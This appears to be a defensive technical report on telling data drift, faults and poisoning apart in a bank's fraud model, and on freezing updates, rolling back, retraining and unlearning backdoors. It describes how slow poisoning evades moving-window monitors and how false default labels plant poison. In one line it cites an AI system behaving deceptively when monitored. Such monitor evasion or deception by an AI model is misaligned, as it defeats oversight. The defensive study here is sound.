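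Prinster and colleagues report that risk-tracking methods like Podkopaev and Ramdas's tend to detect harmful changes more slowly than betting methods. They later added a missing assumption to their theory, which they say doesn't affect their experiments. Their diagnosis doesn't include attacks, and the system might adapt to mild poisoning as it would to a mild change in the inputs. For the bank, an alarm from either betting method is a reason to investigate, but harm measured on trusted labels is a better reason to stop updates.

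### Fixed and moving reference windows

In some of the wine experiments, the gambler's winnings stopped growing after a while because red wines no longer looked unusual. A PSI monitor has the same weakness if its reference window moves forward with the data, as in the earlier example of slow poisoning.

Suppose the share of payments above €100 starts at 20% and grows by half a percentage point a day. The bank compares each day's share with the share one week earlier and with the share in the original data.

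| Day | Share above €100 | PSI against a week earlier | PSI against the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 23.5% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 14 | 27.0% | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| 21 | 30.5% | 0.006 | 0.059 |
| 28 | 34.0% | 0.006 | 0.101 |

The weekly comparison stays below 0.01 throughout, while the fixed comparison passes 0.1 on day 28. The bank could lower the weekly limit to 0.005, which would catch this attack. But ordinary differences between weeks may well be larger than that, and a more patient attacker could stay below the new limit too.

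A fixed reference would raise the same alarm if customers were simply buying more expensive things, and would keep raising it every day until people stopped paying attention. The bank should therefore use both windows, since together they are more informative than either alone.

| Against last week | Against the original data | What probably happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden change | Check recent releases and feeds |
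| Quiet | Alarm | A slow change, or an old one that has lasted | Find out which accounts and merchants caused it, and compare the frozen and current models |
| Alarm | Quiet | A return to normal, such as the end of a holiday or the repair of a feed | Record it, and check what last week's data did to the model |

The original data will eventually be too old to be useful, but the bank should replace them only after checking the newer data against trusted labels. Resetting the reference just to silence the alarm may make an attacker's records the standard for judging later ones. Keeping the old reference as well is easy and lets a later investigator repeat the comparison. For seasonal changes, the same month of the previous year is a useful third reference.

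### Watching high-risk groups separately

Xin and colleagues argue that overall monitors can miss a change in the cases that matter most. DriftGuard, their system for moderating toxic comments, has one monitor for the language as a whole and others for attacks on people's identity, the model's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicts and the toxic comments it misses. They tested it on later comments from the Civil Comments dataset and on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to be difficult for models. The table shows four of the monitors, and bold marks the ones that raised an alarm.

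| Monitor | Alarm threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between old and new language | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Rise in the share of identity attacks | 0.5 points | **3.3 points** | Not available |
| Rise in average entropy | 0.03 | 0.007 | **0.219** |
| Rise in missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | 0.5 points | **1.2 points** | **13.1 points** |

The overall monitor raised no alarm on either dataset, even though the model classified only 56% of the DynaHate comments correctly. This is a good argument for separate monitors, but the result depends heavily on the thresholds. With a limit of 0.05, the overall monitor would have raised an alarm on both datasets. Xin and colleagues describe their thresholds as operating choices and report no false-alarm rate for any of them.

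Some of the thresholds may be too low. If the true share of missed toxic comments is 7%, its standard error in a batch of 6,500 comments is about 0.3 percentage points. Chance alone would then push the measured share past the 0.5-point limit in about 6% of batches, even with an exact reference share. The observed rise of 1.2 points is well above that limit. But DriftGuard acts if any of seven measures crosses its threshold, so false alarms add up. The monitor for missed toxic comments also used true labels, which would arrive late in practice.

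After an alarm, DriftGuard updates the model with 800 selected examples. On Civil Comments, this raised recall from 84.5% to 87.8%, compared with 85.0% for the same number of random examples balanced between toxic and harmless. However, this selection would be dangerous if someone had poisoned the labels, because DriftGuard chooses 85% of the examples for having labels that conflict most with the model's scores, and false labels create such conflicts. At the bank, the same alarm should stop updates until somebody has checked the labels.

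The bank could monitor new accounts, gift-card purchases and its largest merchants separately in this way. These groups are small and there are many of them, so each needs a limit that accounts for its sample size and the number of tests.

### Choosing values without a standard

The bank can't take these limits from an accepted standard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring as "nascent". The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It lists detecting drift and declining performance as a barrier, along with the lack of reliable labels. Participants wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and one said it was unclear what the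 plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

Rao and colleagues define security monitoring as measuring where a system may be vulnerable to attack and misuse. The only barrier they list specifically for it is that AI systems may behave deceptively when monitored. They don't list telling poisoning from drift as a gap or barrier. This is probably because their report focuses on generative AI, since the experiments on detectors don't suggest that the problem is solved. The report collects opinions and published findings without testing any method, so it is good evidence of what practitioners lack but not of which threshold works.

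The bank can set its thresholds by replaying past data, as it could to test a detector. If its staff can investigate four alerts a month, it might adjust the thresholds until each of last year's quiet months produces about three. It then slowly adds artificial poison to the replay and counts how many poisoned records enter the training set before the first alert. If that number is too high, the bank needs more trusted labels or a better monitor, because lower thresholds would produce more alerts than its staff can check.

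## Freezing updates and rolling back

When an alarm is serious enough to stop automatic updates, the bank usually doesn't know yet whether drift, a fault or poisoning caused it. Some first steps limit the harm in all three cases. The bank then has to decide whether to retrain, restore an older model, or keep updates frozen while it investigates.

### The first hours

The bank should copy the evidence first, because any later step may change it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises making forensic copies, including copies of the model's weights, before trying to contain an attack. The bank needs copies of the current model, recent versions and their training sets, the original payment messages, the labels and the dates they changed, the feature code, the configuration and the access logs. It also has to switch off scheduled deletion, or some logs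 may expire during the investigation.

Next, the bank stops the jobs that train and release a new version each day. The current model stays in service, but other parts of the system may keep updating. A drift detector such as DDM can automatically build a new model when errors rise. The default rule still labels undisputed payments as genuine after 30 days, so the bank should treat those labels as provisional until the investigation ends. Each card's spending averages also change with every purchase, so an attacker can still influence the frozen model's features.

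The bank then quarantines the suspect feed by storing its records where no training job can read them. It should keep collecting them, since they are evidence and most may be genuine. Quarantine is harder if the live model also needs the feed, for example when a supplier provides the device type for every payment. Cutting off the feed would leave that feature empty, which could do more damage than the original problem. The bank can blank the feature in old labelled payments to measure how much accuracy falls. If accuracy falls a lot, the bank needs another source for the feature or a simpler model that doesn't use it.

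Finally, the bank stops using the model for its riskiest decisions. Suppose 70 of its 70,000 daily payments exceed €5,000, and investigators have time to review 20 of them. The bank could require all 70 cardholders to confirm the payment in its app and send the 20 most unusual cases to investigators. These hand-written rules don't learn from the suspect data, so poisoning that data can't change them. App confirmation offers little protection if the attacker controls the cardholder's account, so the bank has good reason to save the human reviews for accounts that are new or have recently changed their contact details.

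### Comparing the costs of three actions

Suppose the bank estimates the following costs, in thousands of euros. The figures are invented, and each covers losses and staff time until the bank fixes the problem.

| Action | Drift | Fault | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain now | 10 | 60 | 200 |
| Roll back | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Freeze and investigate | 25 | 20 | 60 |

Retraining does little harm only under drift, because under poisoning or a fault the new version learns from bad records. Rolling back does little harm under poisoning if the older version is clean, but under drift that version is out of date, and under a fault it may receive the same broken values as the current one. Freezing is never the most harmful of the three actions, though it is the least harmful only under a fault.

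An action's expected loss is the sum of its losses under the three possible causes, each multiplied by the probability of that cause. The table shows these sums for three sets of probabilities, with the lowest-loss action in bold.

| Drift, fault, poisoning | Retrain now | Roll back | Freeze and investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 9.5 + 2.4 + 2 = **13.9** | 38 + 1.6 + 0.15 = 39.75 | 23.75 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 25.15 |
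| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 6 + 18 + 20 = 44 | 24 + 12 + 1.5 = 37.5 | 15 + 6 + 6 = **27** |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 4 + 12 + 80 = 96 | 16 + 8 + 6 = **30** | 10 + 4 + 24 = 38 |

The bank can have reason to respond to possible poisoning even when another cause is more likely. If it has ruled out a fault, freezing updates is cheaper than retraining once the probability of poisoning passes about 10%, and rolling back is cheaper than freezing once that probability passes 25%.

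The earlier examples of gradual and abrupt changes can use the same costs. At the rarely targeted bank, a gradual change has a 1.5% chance of being poisoning, so retraining has the lowest expected cost, at about 16. An abrupt change there is probably a fault, and freezing has the lowest expected cost, at about 23. For the often-targeted system with patient attackers, a gradual change has a 38% chance of being poisoning, and rolling back has the lowest expected cost, at about 30. A gradual change can therefore require opposite responses in two systems with the same costs.

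The probabilities are hard to choose. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 did not involve an attacker. This gives some support to a low starting probability for poisoning, especially since the other 5% can include other attacks, such as model theft. But the incidents were failures that reached the media, so the figure may not apply to monitoring alarms, which are much more ordinary.

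The bank can update its choice as evidence arrives. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 0.6 for drift, 0.3 for a fault and 0.1 for poisoning, freezes updates, and then rules out a fault by replaying the original payment messages. The probability of poisoning rises to 14%, and freezing is still cheapest. The bank then compares the current and frozen models on trusted data. If the result is ten times as likely under poisoning as under drift, the probability of poisoning rises to about 63%, and the bank should roll back. If the result is instead ten times as likely under drift, the probability of poisoning falls below 2%, and the bank should retrain.

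### Which costs the operator must estimate

For drift, the bank needs to estimate how much it would lose each day if the model stopped updating. It can replay an earlier change in fraud without updates and count the extra fraud that the model misses. To estimate the loss from a rollback, it can run the older version on recent payments with trusted labels. It can easily work out staff time from past investigations.

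The cost of retraining on poisoned data is the hardest to estimate, because the bank may never have had a confirmed case, but the decision often doesn't depend on the exact figure. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, freezing remains cheaper than retraining unless the cost of retraining on poisoned data is below 30, rather than the assumed 200.

The length of the investigation matters more. Suppose the freezing costs in the table assume €5,000 of staff time and a ten-day investigation, with daily losses of €2,000 under drift, €1,500 under a fault and €5,500 under poisoning. With the same probabilities, the expected loss is

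0.6 · 2,000 + 0.3 · 1,500 + 0.1 · 5,500 = €2,200 a day

Freezing for ten days therefore costs €27,000 on average, while rolling back costs €37,500. If the bank expects the investigation to take more than about 15 days, rolling back at the start is cheaper. This gives a rough way to set the deadline for a freeze. By the same calculation, a ready-made trusted set saves about €2,200 for each day it takes off the investigation.

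### Finding the last known good version

The last known good version is the newest one that the bank believes predates the problem. To find it after poisoning, the bank has to estimate the dwell time, the time between the first poisoned record and its discovery.

If the attacker relied on the 30-day default labels and the dwell time is D days, the newest clean version is D − 30 days old. If D is less than 30, the current model is still clean and the bank only needs to quarantine the planted payments. False disputes and false answers to investigators can enter the training set the next day, so if the attacker used those, the newest clean version is about D days old. If an intruder edited stored records, the newest clean version is the last one trained before the edit, however old the payments are.

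The bank will rarely know D exactly. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the dwell time is at most 45 days, an 80% chance that it is at most 60, 95% that it is at most 90, and 98% that it is at most 120. Each day of a version's age costs €250, and restoring a version that already contains poison costs €60,000. For default labels, this gives:

| Age of the version | Chance that it is clean | Cost of its age | Expected cost of restoring poison | Total |
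|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 50% | €3,750 | €30,000 | €33,750 |
| 30 days | 80% | €7,500 | €12,000 | €19,500 |
| 60 days | 95% | €15,000 | €3,000 | €18,000 |
| 90 days | 98% | €22,500 | €1,200 | €23,700 |

The 60-day-old version is the best choice here, by a small margin. An operator whose data change faster would lose more with each day of age and should choose a newer version. For a model that controls something dangerous, restoring a poisoned version would do much more harm, so an older version would be better.

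Testing old versions on trusted data can narrow the range. If the bank has saved 90 daily versions, it can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the start of the damage, and repeat. This takes about seven tests, but it finds the date when the damage became measurable, which may be well after the first poisoned version. In the earlier example, the planted payments' share of the training set rose by a twelfth of a percentage point a day. If accuracy falls measurably only once that share reaches 2%, about the first 24 poisoned versions will pass the tests. The bank should therefore roll back to a version earlier than the last one that passes.

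These tests would probably miss a backdoor, so for that the bank has to rely on the dates of the suspect records. This leaves more uncertainty, because the bank may not have found the earliest suspect record. The Coalition's containment and recovery steps include rolling back to a secure version, but give no method for identifying one when nobody knows when the attack began.

### Restoring parts that belong together

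A restored model can fail if the system around it has changed. Suppose the bank restores a version from 60 days ago that expects amounts in euros, but engineers have since changed the feature code to use cents. Or a supplier may have renumbered its merchant categories, so the code for supermarkets now means jewellers. Data-quality checks may miss both errors.

The decision threshold is also specific to each model version. If the old version scores risky payments around 0.7 and the current one scores them around 0.4, the bank can't use the current threshold with the old version. With a threshold of 0.4, the old version might send investigators many times more payments than they can check.

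The bank therefore needs a release record that ties each model to its training data, feature code, software libraries, supplier formats, thresholds and rules. Even if the bank only wants the old model back, it needs the training data to trace bad predictions and to train a replacement. Most payments appear in many versions' training sets, so instead of storing 90 complete copies, the bank can store each payment once and record which payments and labels each version used.

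Signatures can protect these records. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced a companion guide to signing machine-learning files so that their records are hard to tamper with. If the signature is valid, the bank knows it is restoring the file it released, but the model may already have been poisoned when the bank signed it.

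Before a restored version goes live, the bank can use it to rescore a day's payments from when that version was last in service. If the new scores don't match the logged ones, some part of the system probably comes from a different date. The bank should practise this before an emergency, and the Coalition recommends testing restoration regularly.

After the bank has restored the model and its code, the stored averages for each card may still reflect planted payments, because they include every recent purchase. The bank has to recalculate the averages without the quarantined records.

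### Why a rollback can fail

A rollback fails if the restored model is already poisoned. This can easily happen if the bank goes back to last week's version because the alarm went off this week. Accuracy may even improve a little, since last week's training set contained less poison, and the team may close the investigation. Before it does, the bank should compare the restored version with a still older one on trusted data.

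If the poisoned records are still in the data store, restoring a clean model helps only until the bank restarts daily training, when the next version will learn from them. Some of the poison may not have reached the training set yet. If an attacker has planted 3,500 undisputed payments a day, about 105,000 are waiting for their default labels at any time. Even if the attacker stops today, those payments will enter the training set over the next 30 days. The bank therefore has to keep updates frozen and remove or relabel the planted records before it can safely rebuild the model.

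A rollback also fails if the fault is in the live feed. In the earlier comparison of two models, a fault at prediction time reduced both to 85%, so replacing one with the other would not have helped. The bank would lose the benefit of the newer model's training on recent fraud and still have the broken feed. It may need to restore the feed or a configuration file instead, as Cloudflare did to end most of its outage.

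A short trial can show in advance whether rolling back would help. The bank runs the older version alongside the current one on recent payments with trusted labels, using the features the live system logged, but doesn't let the older version make decisions. If the older version does no better, rolling back would bring no immediate benefit. The trial is less useful against a backdoor, because the older version may be safer even if both score the same.

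### When the security team takes over

The data team can usually handle drift and accidental faults by itself. The security team should take over once there is specific evidence that somebody acted without permission, such as a stored file that changed without an authorised correction, hundreds of new accounts on three phones, or false labels that repeatedly benefit one merchant. A rise in PSI alone is not enough reason for the security team to take over.

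The bank can act before accuracy falls. A presentation on AI incidents published by NIST quotes the incident definition in the 2025 playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership run by the US agency CISA. The definition covers any event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently threatens an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Planted records in the training queue would meet it even before a model is trained on them. The presentation lists data poisoning among such attacks and puts malfunctions that cause harm in a separate category.

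After the handover, the security team controls the copied evidence and records who handles it. It should limit who knows about the investigation, because an employee may be involved. It may delay blocking the suspect accounts, since blocking them would warn the attacker. Quarantine keeps their payments out of training without any visible sign, so the team can watch the accounts for longer. If the accounts are also stealing money, the bank should block them immediately.

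The data team still does much of the work, because the security team may not know how labels and features enter the model. In the Coalition's sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. AI engineers carry out both steps, and legal staff are consulted before the model goes offline. The bank should assign these roles before an incident, so that an engineer who sees an alarm at night knows whether they may roll back without permission.

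The Coalition's guidance is less helpful for deciding whether an attack has happened. It classifies drift as a performance failure and poisoning as a security vulnerability, but lists both as possible causes of a change in the same drift metrics. Its sample playbook for poisoning calls for scanning the training data for distribution shifts and odd labels, and then having a person confirm how likely poisoning is. The playbook doesn't explain how to rule out drift or a fault, and it ends without containment or recovery steps. The overall response plan is also written for large language models and the systems built on them, so a bank with a conventional fraud model has to adapt it.

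Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the agencies' data-security advice, recommends updating incident-response plans to cover both poisoning and drift. This is sensible because either problem can trigger the same alarm. With a single plan, responders can take the same first steps for every alarm and involve the security team only when the evidence warrants it.

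### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats data poisoning as a cybersecurity risk. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. High-risk systems include those used for certain listed purposes, such as credit scoring and hiring, and some safety components of regulated products. The entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so these duties probably would not apply to the bank's fraud model, though they would apply to a model that decides who gets a loan.

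*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The duty depends on the harm, so both attacks and pipeline faults can trigger it. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This is another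 reason to copy everything before a rollback.

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring systems after their release. The amended *Article 113* did not postpone the chapter on incident reporting, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until the postponed dates, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before then.

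According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system for one of the listed purposes that is on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A bank that retrains its credit model daily should ask its lawyers when an update counts as a substantial modification.

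Other laws may require a report sooner. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that financial firms may already have to report AI-related incidents under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in the financial sector. For the bank's fraud model, DORA is likely to matter more than the AI Act. If the attacker accessed customers' personal data, the bank may also have to report a breach under the General Data Protection Regulation.

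## Retraining after drift and after poisoning

Once the bank has settled on a cause, it can retrain the model. After drift, it needs to train the model on recent records as they are, but after poisoning or a fault, it has to correct those records first.

### When an update pays

For confirmed drift, an update pays if the losses it prevents exceed its cost. That cost includes computing, staff time for checks and the risk of releasing a defective version. Suppose each day without an update adds €50 to the bank's daily fraud losses. If the bank updates every τ days and each update costs c, the average daily cost is roughly

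c/τ + 50τ/2

This is lowest when τ = √(2c/50). An automatic update that costs €25 is therefore worth doing every day, and one that takes €2,500 of staff time every ten days.

The formula assumes steady drift and enough labels to learn from. After a sudden change, the bank may gain little by updating before it has examples of the new pattern. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to sort bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. They found no significant improvement with 75 labelled messages, but accuracy rose from 18.2% to 39.8% with 150 and to 46.8% with 300.

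*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs the cost of retraining against a "staleness cost", the performance lost by keeping an old model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up both kinds of cost over a planning period:

total cost = eN · (α · r + Σ error rate in each period)

Here e is the cost of one mistake, N is the number of predictions per period, and r is the number of retrainings. The ratio α = c/(eN) is the cost of one retraining, c, divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong.

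They also derive an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. If one more period of data changes a model's error rate by at most L, the best number of retrainings over T periods is at most T − √(α/L). With T = 10, L = 0.01 and α = 0.81, the limit is 10 − 9 = 1. The limit is loose, because retraining in every period would reduce the total error in this example by at most 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 0.10 = 0.55, which is less than the 0.81 cost of a single retraining.

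To decide when to retrain, Regol and colleagues forecast the error rates of current and future models:

1. Take a few earlier datasets (seven in the main experiments) and the models trained on them, and measure each model's error on later data.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts error from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and a summary of how the data shifted.
3. Use the regression to estimate a range of total costs for retraining now and for keeping the current model.
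4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining than without it.

CARA, the method from the 2023 paper, was tested on five real datasets and two artificial ones. The table gives results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. The last row shows the best possible schedule if every future error rate were known in advance.

| Method | Retrainings if cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost | Retrainings if expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost |
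|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain when ADWIN detects drift | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Regol and colleagues | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN triggered the same number of retrainings at either price because a drift detector doesn't use costs. Over the whole range of costs, the forecasting method did best on six of the seven datasets and came a close second to CARA on flight delays, though some of the differences were tiny. All the experiments assumed the labels were correct, so the bank should use the method only after it has confirmed drift on trusted data.

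A change in the inputs does not by itself justify retraining. If holiday shoppers buy more of the things that the model already judges well, retraining will improve it little. The bank does need new examples to train on if the model judges the growing kind of payment badly. If fraud becomes more common but looks the same, the bank can multiply the odds implied by every score by the same factor, without retraining.

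An update can also help when there is no alarm. Saeed and colleagues compared two rules for accepting an update. Their older rule required evidence that the inputs had shifted or accuracy had fallen. For one set of user requests, it never led to an update, and accuracy ended at 78%. Their newer rule tested whether an update would improve the model, and accuracy on those requests reached 88%.

### How much old data to keep

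When a pattern has changed, training on old records of it makes the model less accurate. In the gift-card example, no gift-card purchases from new phones were fraudulent before the gang became active, and about 2% have been since. If the bank trains on 60 days of payments and the gang has been active for only the last ten, about 0.33% of these purchases in the training set are fraudulent, so the model will underestimate the risk sixfold. The bank could drop the older gift-card purchases and keep the other old payments, which are still as likely to be fraudulent as they were before.

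Discarding all old data would usually be a mistake. Saeed and colleagues trained their small model on a sequence of new tasks and mixed stored examples from earlier tasks into each update. Without the stored examples, final average accuracy was 4.8 points lower. Accuracy on the original tasks barely changed, but accuracy on the bank messages, the first new task, fell from 54.7% to 42.8%. The bank also needs old records to handle seasonal drift.

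With a shorter window, poisoned data also makes up a larger share of the training set but drops out sooner. If an attacker plants 5% of one day's payments, those payments make up about 0.08% of a 60-day training set and stay there for 60 days. In a ten-day set, they make up 0.5% and stay for ten days. The bank can choose a window length by training candidate models on 15, 30 and 60 days of data and comparing them on recent trusted payments.

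### Rebuilding after poisoning

After poisoning, a bank needs to find out when the first bad record arrived, because planted records keep affecting the model long after the attack stops. Suppose the bank retrains daily on the latest 90 days of labelled payments, and an attacker plants payments on three consecutive days. Each day's records help train 90 versions, so the attack affects 92 versions in total, or about three months of updates. If the attacker relied on default labels that arrive after 30 days, the last affected version comes out about four months after the attack began.

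The bank can avoid this wait by tracing the affected records and removing or relabelling them. If a real fraud has a false "genuine" label, the bank should correct it, because fraud examples are scarce. If the attacker invented a payment to influence the model, the bank should remove it even if its label is correct, because it distorts the mix of payments. Uncertain cases can stay in quarantine until someone checks them.

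Removing most of the poison may not be enough. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data. Retraining without the records identified as manipulated failed to undo the damage, even when 80% of the manipulated records had been identified. In a set of a million records, that would leave 2,000 poisoned ones. Schoepf and Foster (2024) also warn in *Potion* that unidentified poison left in the training data can teach the trigger to the new model. The bank should therefore lean towards removing too much, for example every payment from a suspect group of accounts during the attack. It should then check on trusted data how much this reduces accuracy.

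The new model needs clean starting parameters as well as clean data. To save time, some operators continue training the previous model instead of starting from scratch. If that model was poisoned, some of the damage can remain even after they remove every bad record.

Experiments on a related problem suggest that resetting a model fully to a clean version works better than resetting it partially. Mishra tested RDumb++ on an image classifier that kept adjusting to unlabelled pictures while in use, so mistaken adjustments could build up. The classifier received nine streams of a million pictures each, with changing distortions such as fog and frost.

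| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 16.8% |
| Return to the starting version on a fixed schedule | 41.6% |
| Return fully when entropy changes sharply | 44.2% |
| Return partway when entropy changes sharply | 41.7% |

The full reset gained 5.7 points over the fixed schedule when the distortions changed fastest, but only 0.5 points when they changed slowest. The paper's conclusion gives a gain of 3 to 5 points, but the averages in its results support at most 2.6. There was no attacker, and the starting version was clean by design. At the bank, an attacker could deliberately set off automatic resets as well as automatic pauses.

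Before releasing the rebuilt model, the bank should test it for the behaviour the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, it can again add the suspected mark to known frauds. Suppose the poisoned model misses 60 of 300 frauds without the mark and 280 with it. If the rebuilt model misses about 60 in both cases, this mark no longer works. For an attack that protected one merchant, the bank should test the model on frauds at that merchant.

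The bank also has to close the route the attacker used, or the next updates will bring the poison back. If somebody sent payments from their own card to their own merchant account and never disputed them, the bank could stop assigning default labels when the two accounts share an owner or a device. If an intruder edited stored files, the bank needs to change the stolen credentials and restrict who can write to those files.

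### Removing poison without a full rebuild

A full rebuild may be impractical for a very large model. Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular records from a trained model with a fraction of the computing. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods under generous conditions. Each method received a list of every poisoned record and could use up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. The models were an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model used to classify whether film reviews were positive.

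No method removed every kind of poison. In one experiment, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 had reduced the classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from full retraining. But the same method typically failed against targeted poison, even though overall accuracy remained competitive. An operator who checked only overall accuracy could therefore believe the poison was gone. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned records, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

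Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned records move the model's parameters further than ordinary records, so a short treatment may not move them back. They also seem to move the parameters in a direction that clean records hardly affect. For example, if poisoning moves a model's two parameters from (0, 0) to (0, 5), and training on clean records changes only the first, the second will stay at 5 however long the training lasts. The evidence for both comes from simple linear models, so these reasons may not fully explain the failures in larger models.

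The researchers also found that a standard test for unlearning could be misleading. It checks whether an outsider can tell that a record was in the training data. Most methods did well on this test, yet a more sensitive one still found traces of the poison. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that models that have unlearned data can still be told apart from retrained ones, even when the forgotten data was clean.

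Later work has had more success with backdoors. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, start by making the backdoor stronger. They train the poisoned model a little more on 2,000 images with the trigger and record how its parameters change. They then subtract a multiple of that change from the poisoned model:

θ_cleaned = θ_poisoned − α · (θ_strengthened − θ_poisoned)

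θ stands for all of the model's parameters, and α (unrelated to the cost ratio above) sets how much to subtract. The researchers tested three kinds of trigger on three image datasets with CLIP, a large model that links images and text. The triggers worked on 91% to 100% of images before the treatment and on at most 2% after it. The cleaned models kept about 96% of their accuracy on ordinary images, with one model's accuracy falling from 88.8% to 85.6%.

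This is a strong result, but it doesn't contradict the earlier failures. The main experiments assume that the operator knows the trigger and has examples of it. A second version reconstructs an unknown trigger from the model and keeps over 90% of clean accuracy. Neither version handles false labels that have no trigger.

Unlearning may do better than retraining if the operator has found only a little of the poison. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) weakens the parameters that matter most for the known poisoned records. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, SSD removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. This is plausible because the model learns the same trigger from every poisoned record, so the operator can use the known records to find the parameters that the unknown ones affected. Schoepf and Foster's improved version of SSD reduced the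 average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But SSD was one of the eight methods that failed in the broader tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, so its success against a simple trigger is weak evidence that it would work against subtler attacks.

The bank's fraud model is small enough to retrain quickly, so the bank has little reason to use unlearning. A company with a large language model may have to use unlearning as a temporary measure, and should then test the attacked behaviour as carefully as it would after a rebuild.

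### Repairing the data after a fault

After a pipeline fault, the bank should repair the feed and recompute every stored value the fault affected. Suppose a customer makes 30 purchases of €20, and the system records one as €2,000. The customer's average rises from €20 to €86. Even after the supplier corrects the feed, the model will keep receiving the wrong average until the bank recalculates it or the purchase becomes too old to count.

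The bank needs to retrain only if the model learned from faulty records. If the bank froze updates before any of those records entered the training set, the current model should work normally once its inputs are correct. Labels arrive at different times, so the bank has to check the exact training sets to see whether they include faulty records.

If the model did learn from the fault, the bank should recompute the features from the original payment messages and retrain. If a file of disputes went missing, it should load the file, correct the labels and retrain. When the original values no longer exist, the bank can leave out the affected days or mark the field as missing, and compare the two on trusted data. It should release the repaired feed and the retrained model together, so that the model always receives the kind of values it learned from.

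### Checks before release

A new version can be harmful whatever the original problem was, so the bank should compare every candidate with the current model on trusted data. SHIFT-JEV includes such a check, which its designers call an expected-gain gate. The procedure keeps an update only if it meets two conditions:

- The candidate does better on labelled examples from the new task that it did not train on, with a p-value below 0.10 in a sign test. This test counts only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.
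- Accuracy on earlier tasks falls by no more than five percentage points.

Saeed and colleagues tried this on two language models, with 600 million and 4 billion parameters, and ran each experiment three times. Three of the four batches of training data contained something new, and the fourth, a control, had more of the original tasks.

On the smaller model, the gate accepted all three useful updates and rejected the control every time. The model's final accuracy averaged 70.5%, compared with 68.1% for the best rival method. Most of this advantage came from other parts of the procedure, such as the stored examples. Removing the gate lowered average accuracy by only 1.2 points, and accuracy fell in only two of the three runs.

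On the larger model, the gate was too strict. In all three runs, it rejected an update for financial posts that had gained 2.5 to 7.5 points on the 80 test examples. The model finished at 79.9%, while the rivals reached 80.3% to 81.2%. The gate rejected the update because the test set was small. Suppose only the candidate is right on 13 of the 80 examples and only the current model is right on 7. The gain is 7.5 points, but the p-value is about 0.13. With four times as many examples and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.005.

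The experiments included no poisoning. A poisoned update could pass the gate if the bank took its test examples from the suspect feed, so the bank needs independently labelled examples for this comparison. The five-point allowance also lets losses accumulate, because three updates that each lose four points would all pass. The bank should compare each candidate with a frozen model as well as with yesterday's version.

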